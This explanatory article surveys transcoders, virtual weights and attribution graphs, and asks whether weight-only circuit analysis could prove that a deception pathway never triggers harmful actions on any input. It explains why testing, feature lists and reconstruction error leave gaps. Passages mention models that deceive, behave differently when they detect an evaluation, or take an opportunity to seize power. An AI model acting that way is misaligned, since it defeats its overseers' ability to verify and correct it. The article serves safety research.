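# Whether circuit analysis from weights alone could support safety claims that hold for all inputs

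## Features, transcoders and weights that do not depend on the input

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input.

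Developers mostly judge a model's safety by testing it, and tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try. The same weights govern the model's behaviour on every prompt, so an analyst who could read them might be able to show that a dangerous pathway, such as one from an internal representation of deception to a harmful action, never operates on any input. No published work has done this for a language model. The idea is now concrete enough to examine, largely because of the transcoder, a tool that re-expresses part of a model as a large set of more interpretable units joined by fixed numbers. Understanding those numbers requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

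### The residual stream, MLP layers and attention

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A series of layers then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running total, called the *residual stream*, as a communication channel. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

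In the usual shorthand, a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" when it adds its result back. Because both operations are linear, one can multiply the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix to find how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call the product a *virtual weight*. It links two layers that the architecture does not connect directly, however many other layers are between them.

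Each layer has two parts. One is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

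The other part, attention, moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that run side by side, and each head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices (the QK circuit) compare the current position with the earlier ones and produce an attention pattern, a set of non-negative proportions that sum to one. That settles where the head looks. Its output and value matrices (the OV circuit) settle what the head copies from there. If $A_{pq}$ is the share of attention that position $p$ gives to position $q$, the head adds

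$$\sum_q A_{pq}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_q$$

to the stream at position $p$. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is the same for every text. The proportions $A_{pq}$ are not, since the head computes them afresh from the text, and most of the methods below simply hold them at the values observed on one prompt.

### More features than dimensions

To interpret a model, an analyst needs units that each have a clear meaning. Individual neurons in language models often don't, because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation and demonstrated it in networks small enough to understand completely. Their *features* were the numbers in a synthetic input. They trained a network to compress these features into fewer dimensions and then recover them.

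In one case the network had five features and two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were active less often, it represented more of them, and when they were sparse enough it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can remove these small readings if few features are active at once. The researchers use the term *superposition* for a network representing more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another.

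Superposition has been shown directly only in small networks, but nearly everything that follows assumes it. If a model stores its concepts as many overlapping directions, listing its neurons won't identify those concepts, and researchers have to learn a larger set of directions from data. They first did so with the *sparse autoencoder*, a wide network that learns to reproduce a vector from inside the model using a few active features. This method finds the features at one place in the model but does not describe how the model uses them to compute the features at the next.

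### Transcoders

A transcoder has almost the same shape as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's *output*, so it is a substitute for the layer and can stand in its place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, defines it with two equations:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

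$$\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are the activations of the transcoder's features. Every feature has two vectors of its own. Its *encoder vector*, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is the direction it reads from the residual stream. Its *decoder vector*, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it writes back, scaled by how active it is. Training minimises

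$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

averaged over a large sample of text. The first term penalises a poor copy of the MLP's output. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. A larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active features at the price of a worse copy, and no setting in practice makes the copy exact.

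The *cross-layer transcoder* extends the design. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at the AI company Anthropic, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ for the reconstructed MLP output there,

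$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. All layers are trained together on a loss that sums every layer's squared reconstruction error and adds a sparsity penalty of the form $\lambda \sum \tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$. Because the tanh levels off, the penalty increases little when a strongly active feature becomes stronger, so it roughly counts active features.

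Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on any one token. Cross-layer transcoders also shorten the chains of features that an analyst has to follow. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read, but it misdescribes the mechanism if the original model really does build up "Copenhagen" over seven steps.

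Outside researchers can also do this kind of work. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used existing transcoders for the open-weight models Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and cross-layer transcoders for the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Splitting an influence into two factors

The reason to prefer transcoders for reading weights is a short piece of algebra in the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. Take a feature $i$ in an early layer's transcoder and a feature $j$ in a later one. Before its ReLU, feature $j$ computes the dot product of its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ with the residual stream, plus a bias:

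$$h_j = \mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j$$

The residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of everything written so far. One of the terms in that sum is the output of the early transcoder, which is itself a sum: each of its features contributes its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ multiplied by its activation $z_i$. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the part of $h_j$ that comes directly from feature $i$ is

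$$z_i(\text{input}) \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

The first factor changes with the input text, while the second, the virtual weight between the two features, is a product of two vectors that are fixed after training. The virtual weight is therefore *input-invariant*, meaning that anyone with the model's weights can compute it without running any prompts.

A three-dimensional example illustrates this. Features 1 and 2 are in an early layer, with decoder vectors $(0.5,\,1,\,0)$ and $(1,\,-1,\,2)$. Feature 3 is in a later layer, with encoder vector $(2,\,1,\,-1)$ and a bias of $-4$. The virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 3 is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times (-1) = 2$. From feature 2 to feature 3 it is $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$. Suppose nothing else writes to the stream, and consider three prompts.

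| Prompt | Activation of feature 1 | Activation of feature 2 | Input to feature 3, with bias | Activation of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 − 4 = −5 | 0 |

The connection weights, 2 and −1, are the same in every row, but whether feature 3 fires varies. The virtual weight from feature 1 is not enough to determine this. Feature 1 is exactly as active on prompt B as on prompt A, but on prompt B feature 2 cancels its effect. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) states a related condition for transcoders that keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input. Its derivation fixes the set of active features to those active on the input under analysis, since a feature can drop out merely because others outrank it.

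The formula also covers only the direct route through the residual stream, at a single token position. Feature $i$ can also affect feature $j$ through an attention head. That effect has one fixed factor, $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot (W_O W_V\,\mathbf{d}_i)$, and two that depend on the text, the activation of feature $i$ and the attention pattern. Feature $i$ can also act through intermediate features, each with its own threshold.

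### Why sparse autoencoder features do not factorise

With sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP, the same manoeuvre fails. The influence of a feature before the layer on a feature after it has to pass through the layer's neurons, and how much gets through depends on which neurons are on. To first order, the fixed number $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$ gives way to

$$\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}\, W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)\, W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

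and the input $\mathbf{x}$ is now in the middle of what was supposed to be the constant part.

Suppose a single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two features before the MLP. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0 if $b$ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 if $b$ is 1. The "weight" from $a$ is therefore 0 on one prompt and 1 on another, and has no general value. The problem is worse in real models, since a sparse autoencoder feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

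A transcoder keeps the nonlinearity but moves it inside the features. A transcoder trained on this toy layer could give the combination "$a$ and $b$ together" its own feature, with fixed incoming weights from $a$ and $b$ and a threshold that their combined input crosses only when both are present. The nonlinearity then determines whether the feature fires, and the connections between features are fixed numbers.

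According to Dunefsky and colleagues, circuit analysis through such features either produces circuits too large to handle or fails to separate what a model does on one input from what it does in general. The second problem arises, for example, with an early feature that responds to Polish surnames. On one prompt, an analyst can use gradients or delete parts of the model to trace which later features it helped switch on. This doesn't establish which other later features it could switch on, whether some of them are unrelated to Poland, or which ones it would suppress on a different text. If something else on the prompt kept a later feature silent, the trace omits that feature, even if its connection to the surname feature is the strongest. Testing more prompts can reveal more effects, but it can't establish that the list is complete.

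With transcoders, the analyst can instead multiply the surname feature's decoder vector by the encoder vector of every later feature and sort the results. The list covers every later feature, including any that no prompt has yet activated. The analyst can also work backwards, multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the token vectors to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger for that feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes cases in which the top-scoring tokens match those found by the usual method of observing which text activates the feature. This is some evidence that scores computed from the weights reflect the model's real behaviour.

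### One prompt or every prompt

The two factors lead to two kinds of map. An *attribution graph* keeps both. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs. Each edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the connection strength. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the start of its acronym, which the model completed as NDAG. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed features that promote the matching first letter, and those fed a feature for saying "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of a word's features in the real model, the matching letter features weakened, as expected from the graph.

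The way such a graph is built ties it to its prompt. To make the graph match the original model exactly, the method adds back an *error term*, which is whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce on that text, and holds the attention patterns at their observed values. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the result "behaves identically to the original model, but only on the given input".

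The other map drops the activations and keeps the weights. Its nodes are all the features, active or not, and its edges are the virtual weights. For cross-layer transcoders, the virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ adds up the decoder vectors that $s$ writes to each layer before $t$ reads, and then takes the dot product with the encoder vector of $t$:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

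Ameisen and colleagues had some success with such a map for arithmetic. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features that were active on at least ten sums, and examined the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense. Features that detect a particular number fed "lookup table" features (one stands for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9"), which in turn fed features for the possible sums. This was a more general form of the pattern in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. But the researchers had used prompts to choose the features, so the analysis was not quite based on weights alone.

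Chen, Li and Peng (2026) draw the same distinction for image models in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They separate an "instance" circuit, which shows what mattered for one picture, from a "global" circuit, in which they look for stable routes such as fur texture to four-legged animal to dog. Their method also depends on data, because they multiply each virtual weight by how often the two features it connects are active together.

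A complete map of connections exists for a very small language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, 256 dimensions and no normalization, fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP, and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs. With the transcoder's error term included, the expanded version reproduces the original model exactly. It is about a hundred times larger, with roughly 331 million parameters compared with 2.9 million, because each pair of endpoints has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream with the others. Many of these are interference weights, which are by-products of that sharing and do nothing useful. Researchers originally studied attribution graphs one prompt at a time to avoid them.

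Still, the map of fixed weights is the one that could support a claim about every input. In the three-dimensional example, feature 2 can never raise feature 3 by the direct route, on any text, because the weight between them is −1 and an activation cannot be negative. The hope is to prove similar claims at full scale. An analyst would identify the features that stand for deception and those that drive some dangerous action, follow every chain of connections from the former to the latter, and show that none can carry enough influence to trigger the action. Turner and colleagues describe the wider ambition as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of this work, no longer has full reverse-engineering as its main focus and now emphasizes research that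 could improve safety sooner. The older goal is still attractive because a conclusion drawn from the weights would cover prompts that nobody has written yet, including those an attacker will write.

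## Stating the claim: what "on no input" requires

### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose a developer runs a million prompts through a model and sees no failures. If each prompt independently had probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3 in a million. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. More generally, zero events in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember this rule whenever a report lists no complications.

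A limit of 3 failures in a million is less reassuring for a language model than for an operation, because a model is used far more often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

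The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they rarely are. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmark prompts tend to come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. If the million prompts fell into groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would carry roughly as much information as 290,000 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 100,000.

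More seriously, the limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the test prompts. All of a model's failures might occur on prompts that the test almost never samples but real users send constantly, and attackers deliberately search for such prompts. Kaur shows that a test with no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless a further assumption links the test distribution to the one in use.

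Better testing can narrow the gap. In one of Kaur's illustrative calculations, an attack campaign elicits the harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as a clean run on about 4,400 fixed prompts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting the harm from the unsafe model. But the developer has to measure the 90% figure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and that figure will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

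One safe answer doesn't show that a model is safe even on that prompt, because language models usually choose each token at random from the probabilities they compute. Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to the same queries and found that the model occasionally gave useful instructions for causing harm in response to some requests it nearly always refused. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also reports failures when researchers repeated the same prompts under the same settings, and warns against relying on three or fewer samples.

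A developer can't check a claim about all inputs by running the model on each one. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at once. That allows $50{,}257^{1024}$ full-length inputs, or about $10^{4814}$. A machine that had checked a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about $10^{26}$. Still, the number of inputs is finite, and the model's weights fix the probability of every next token for any one input, so a claim about all inputs is definitely true or false.

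### Which model, which event, which inputs

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim safety researchers would like to be able to make. Olah notes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution, whereas this claim is about the worst case. He tentatively suggests that a complete set of features would give an analyst something to enumerate.

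A safety claim about all inputs has the form "for every input $x$ in the set $X$, event $E$ does not happen in model $M$". An analyst has to define $X$, $E$ and $M$. Each can be defined in a way that makes the claim easier to prove, and someone could then mistake that proof for a proof of the harder claim.

Virtual weights describe the replacement model, but people use the original. A proof about the replacement applies to the original only if the analyst can also bound how far the two differ on every input in the set. Good agreement on sampled text isn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's, and could be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A proof would be most valuable for those inputs, since tests are least likely to include them.

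The event also needs a careful definition. "The deception feature never drives the action feature" might refer only to the direct connection between the two features or to every route between them. Even if the direct weight is zero, the deception feature could still drive the action feature through attention heads or other features.

A route that raises the target can include negative weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features, so recognising a name helps the model to answer. A deception feature could likewise promote the dangerous action by suppressing a feature that normally suppresses it. Both weights on that route would be negative, so an analyst who searched only for chains of positive weights would miss it. Checking longer routes one at a time also soon becomes impractical, because 30 million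 features form about 450 trillion pairs, and each pair in different layers is a possible two-step detour.

A claim about a feature may also fall short of a claim about a behaviour, because the feature's label may be wrong or cover only part of a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. If the model has no single feature for saying "during", it may well have no single feature for deceiving someone, and a proof about one deception feature would not cover the others.

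Behaviour also has to be defined in terms of text. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define it as a set of forbidden responses, where any continuation of a harmful response is also harmful. Because nobody can list the whole set, they assume an oracle, such as a trained classifier or a human moderator, that labels any given response, so the proof depends on the accuracy of those labels.

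Unless the sampling rule discards unlikely tokens, the claim that a language model never produces a forbidden response is literally false. The model's last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero, so every forbidden response has some probability, however tiny, after every prompt. The analyst has to claim instead that this probability stays below a stated level on every input. The claim that a feature never fires can still be literally true, because the feature's threshold can hold it at exactly zero.

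"All strings" includes every random sequence of tokens. A claim about all of them might fail because of a meaningless string that would never occur by accident but that an attacker might still find. The analyst can choose a smaller set, but it needs an exact definition, such as every prompt that fills in a given template. "Ordinary English" is not defined precisely enough for a proof. If the set is small enough, the analyst can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems through Claude 3.5 Haiku and could record what every feature did on all of them, so statements about that set needed no statistics. With the full record, they also found mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

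Finally, the claim that a model rarely produces harmful outputs is weaker than the claim that it never does, but it is often useful. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each query in a sample was to elicit a harmful output, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether to release a model. But they assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the first 900, so, like ordinary tests, they can miss harmful outputs on inputs outside that distribution.

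### Everything that feeds the target feature

Even the easiest of these claims takes some work to prove. Consider only the replacement model and only the direct connection from a source feature $s$ (deception) to a target feature $t$ (a dangerous action). Whether the target fires depends on the sum of everything that reaches it:

$$h_t = \underbrace{z_s V_{st}}_{\text{source}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq s} z_i V_{it}}_{\text{other features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_q A_{pq}\,\mathbf{e}_t \cdot (W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_q)}_{\text{carried by attention}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_{\text{error}} + c_t$$

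The symbols $z$, $V$ and $\mathbf{e}$ again stand for activations, virtual weights and encoder vectors. The vector $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the combined error of the earlier transcoders at this token position, and $c_t$ combines the biases and the current token's own contribution. The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* derives most of this sum but drops the error, assuming that each transcoder copies its MLP layer well enough. Ameisen and colleagues keep the error as a separate node in their graphs, with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where the error came from. The error has to stay in the sum if the claim is about the original model.

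Each $\mathbf{x}_q$ in the attention term is the residual stream at another token position, which is itself a sum of features, errors and attention outputs from earlier layers. The deception feature may be active at some of those positions too, so part of its influence can arrive through the attention term even when the direct term is zero.

Write $R$ for everything in the sum except the source's direct contribution, and $\theta$ for the target's threshold. With the other terms held as they are, the direct connection makes the difference between firing and not firing only when

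$$\theta - z_s V_{st} < R \le \theta$$

If $R$ is lower, the target stays off even with the source's contribution, and if $R$ is higher, the target would have fired anyway. To prove that a positive connection is never decisive, an analyst must show that $R$ stays outside this window on every input in the set. When the weight is zero or negative, the window is empty, so nothing more needs to be proved about the direct connection.

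The tiny language model that Turner and colleagues expanded into virtual weights has a large connection that almost never matters. It starts from the token "IN", which occurs in capitalised words such as ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths override this weight, and its measured effect on the model's predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures effects on about 537 million tokens of the training corpus, so this result describes typical text. On a sufficiently strange input, the other paths might not override the weight, and it would then matter.

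In the same model, reading one term alone can also mislead. One of the model's features fires strongly only on newline tokens, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature detects where a token is in the text. The attention route also carries information about position, and across 271 sampled contexts the two positional contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant bias.

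The additive form does allow some conclusions that need no data. Ameisen and colleagues use it to show that no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step from separate features for the two numbers. If $h(a,b)$ is the feature's input when the numbers are $a$ and $b$, then each number contributes its own fixed amount, and so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each of two numbers and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither sum is 5, because the two pairs of sums have the same combined total of contributions. This holds for any choice of weights, and it explains why the model needs the "lookup table" features as an intermediate stage. It is also a small example of the kind of argument a safety claim would need, because it rules something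 out without running any prompts. The argument works because only two things vary, whereas hundreds vary in the pathway from deception to action.

### One invented pathway

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out attention. The action feature fires when its input exceeds 1.0. The deception feature's direct connection can add at most 0.2, so it can determine whether the action feature fires only if the rest of the input is between 0.8 and 1.0. The rest comes from 100 other active features, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01, and from an error vector of length 0.5 in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The action feature reads this stream with an encoder vector of length 1 and has no bias.

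To estimate the rest, suppose the signs of the 100 features' contributions and the direction of the error are random. A hundred random steps of 0.01 typically add up to about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, because most of them cancel. A random vector in 1,000 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so the error typically changes the action feature's input by only about $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. In the worst case, all 100 features push upward and the error points exactly along the encoder vector.

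| Part of the rest | Typical size if random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features, 0.01 each | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Error vector of length 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| Both together | about 0.1 | 1.5 |

Under the random assumption, the pathway looks safe. A rest of 0.8 would be about eight times its typical size, which would happen less than once in $10^{15}$ draws, so no realistic amount of testing would find it. But in the worst case the rest is 1.5, well past the window. The stated facts also allow a rest of 0.9, at which point the deception feature pushes the action feature over its threshold. The analyst therefore can't exclude the pathway from these facts, though there may be no actual text that produces the required combination.

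The randomness assumption is also doubtful in a real model. The sign of each virtual weight is fixed, and inputs differ in which features they activate. Related features tend to be active together and to affect later features in the same direction. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital", all with positive connections to the same later features. If many of the 100 features in the example respond to different aspects of one topic, their contributions may add up instead of cancelling.

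The error matters more than its typical size suggests. If some input turned it fully towards the encoder vector, it would contribute 0.5 by itself, and the features would need to add only a little more than 0.3. That takes 66 of them pushing upward and 34 downward. Random signs would give at least 66 upward pushes about once in 1,100 draws, so the change in the error's direction raises the odds from one in $10^{15}$ to about one in 1,100. A better transcoder would help but wouldn't be enough here, because the 100 features could still reach 1.0 with no error at all.

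The analyst needs a limit on the rest that holds whenever the deception feature is active. The rest can't stay below 0.8 on every input, because the action feature presumably has legitimate uses, and when it fires without help from the deception feature, the rest alone must exceed 1.0. Suppose the analyst could show that, on all inputs where the deception feature is active, no more than 40 features push upward and the error is never longer than 0.3. The rest would then be at most 0.7, the deception feature could raise the total to at most 0.9, and the direct connection could never make the action feature fire.

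Virtual weights to the action feature can't give such a limit, because they don't determine which features can be active at the same time. Each of the other features fires when its input crosses its threshold, and that input is another sum of the same kind, one or more layers earlier. The analyst would have to carry limits forward from the tokens through every layer, and the published proofs of this general kind of bound are for very small models.

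The example also makes the favorable assumption that its quantities are upper bounds. In practice, the usual figure of about a hundred active features per token is an average, and the JumpReLU in a cross-layer transcoder doesn't limit how many features can fire or how strongly. Reconstruction error is also usually reported as an average over ordinary text, and it can be far larger on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for password-stealing software in which the words of the request had scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show which features of the prompt led it to refuse.

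## Listing every feature: enumerative safety and its gaps

In the invented pathway, the analyst already knew which features represented deception and the dangerous action, but in a real model someone has to find those features first. A claim about every input requires finding all of them, because a single overlooked deception feature could have the connection the analyst is trying to rule out.

### A list of features in place of a list of inputs

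The proposal to list all of a model's features comes from the discussion of safety strategy in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, but they thought it unclear how to show this. They suggested that a complete list of features would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Nobody can check every input, but the number of features is finite, and the same features are supposed to make up the model's behaviour on all inputs. If 100 features can each be on or off, they have about $10^{30}$ combinations, but an analyst who can understand the features separately has only 100 things to study.

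In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah gives much the same reason for looking for features. He also hopes that features form families, such as one feature for each pairing of a word with a language, so that a person could understand many features by understanding the pattern. He calls the step from a complete list of features to a safety claim "vague, highly speculative".

The plan is now known as *enumerative safety*. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique from later in 2023, credits Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, with the name. The critique argues that the plan is doomed, partly because a feature is not dangerous in itself. If a feature in an image model appears to depict a gun, the model may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise guns.

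A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* had anticipated this objection. With a complete list, an analyst could easily establish that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues expected any model that has to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model needs some notion of deception to follow a crime novel or warn a user about a scam. They therefore proposed the subtler claim that "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". Because this claim is about how features connect, the analyst would have to read the weights between them as well as list them.

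Superposition makes the features hard to list. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, an analyst could find one, remove its direction from the data and look for the next. This fails for the five features arranged as a pentagon. Removing the first feature's direction from the plane leaves a single line, and the other four features project onto it, two pointing each way, with lengths of about 0.95 and 0.59. The two that point the same way now differ only in length, so a weak activation of one can look like a strong activation of the other. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem. One solution they considered was learning a larger set of directions after training, which is what sparse autoencoders and transcoders attempt.

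They also considered the easier option of using the simple procedure only on a narrow range of text, but rejected it. The procedure might work there because features that occur together are often at right angles to each other. A safety claim, however, has to hold for everything the model reads, including text unlike any in its training data.

### Features the dictionary misses

A transcoder's set of features, often called its dictionary, contains only those worth learning from a sample of text, so it can easily omit rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million.

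Suppose a concept matters on one token in a billion, and a developer trains a transcoder on a billion tokens. There is about a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the concept. If the concept appears two or three times, a feature for it would barely reduce the average error, so training will probably use that feature for something more common.

Deception could also be missing from the list of features because a deceptive model need not be thinking about its deception. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who makes this argument. A factory cleaning robot doesn't plan for finding itself in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not have planned for one, though it might still take the opportunity if it came. If no text in the sample triggers the relevant computation, enlarging the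 dictionary won't reveal it.

A large error term is a sign of missing features but doesn't identify them, and a small error on sampled text is no evidence about concepts that the sample lacks. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that to prove no deception circuit exists, they would have to know they hadn't just missed it. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

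One commenter on the essay replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. The safety claim would then be about the stripped-down model, so the developer would no longer have to show that it behaves like the original. The stripped-down model would still have to be good enough to use, perhaps for automating research or overseeing other models.

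Nobody is close to 99.9%. Another commenter knew of no explanation that covered more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further reply questioned whether even the understood part would be safe. Its features might carry information in their exact activation values or differ slightly in meaning from their labels, and thousands of individually sensible rules might combine in ways nobody foresaw.

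### Different dictionaries for the same layer

Two analysts who study the same layer can also produce different lists of features that both accurately reproduce what the layer does. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes the number of features as a "knob" for varying the resolution. A larger dictionary splits the coarse features of a smaller one into finer ones.

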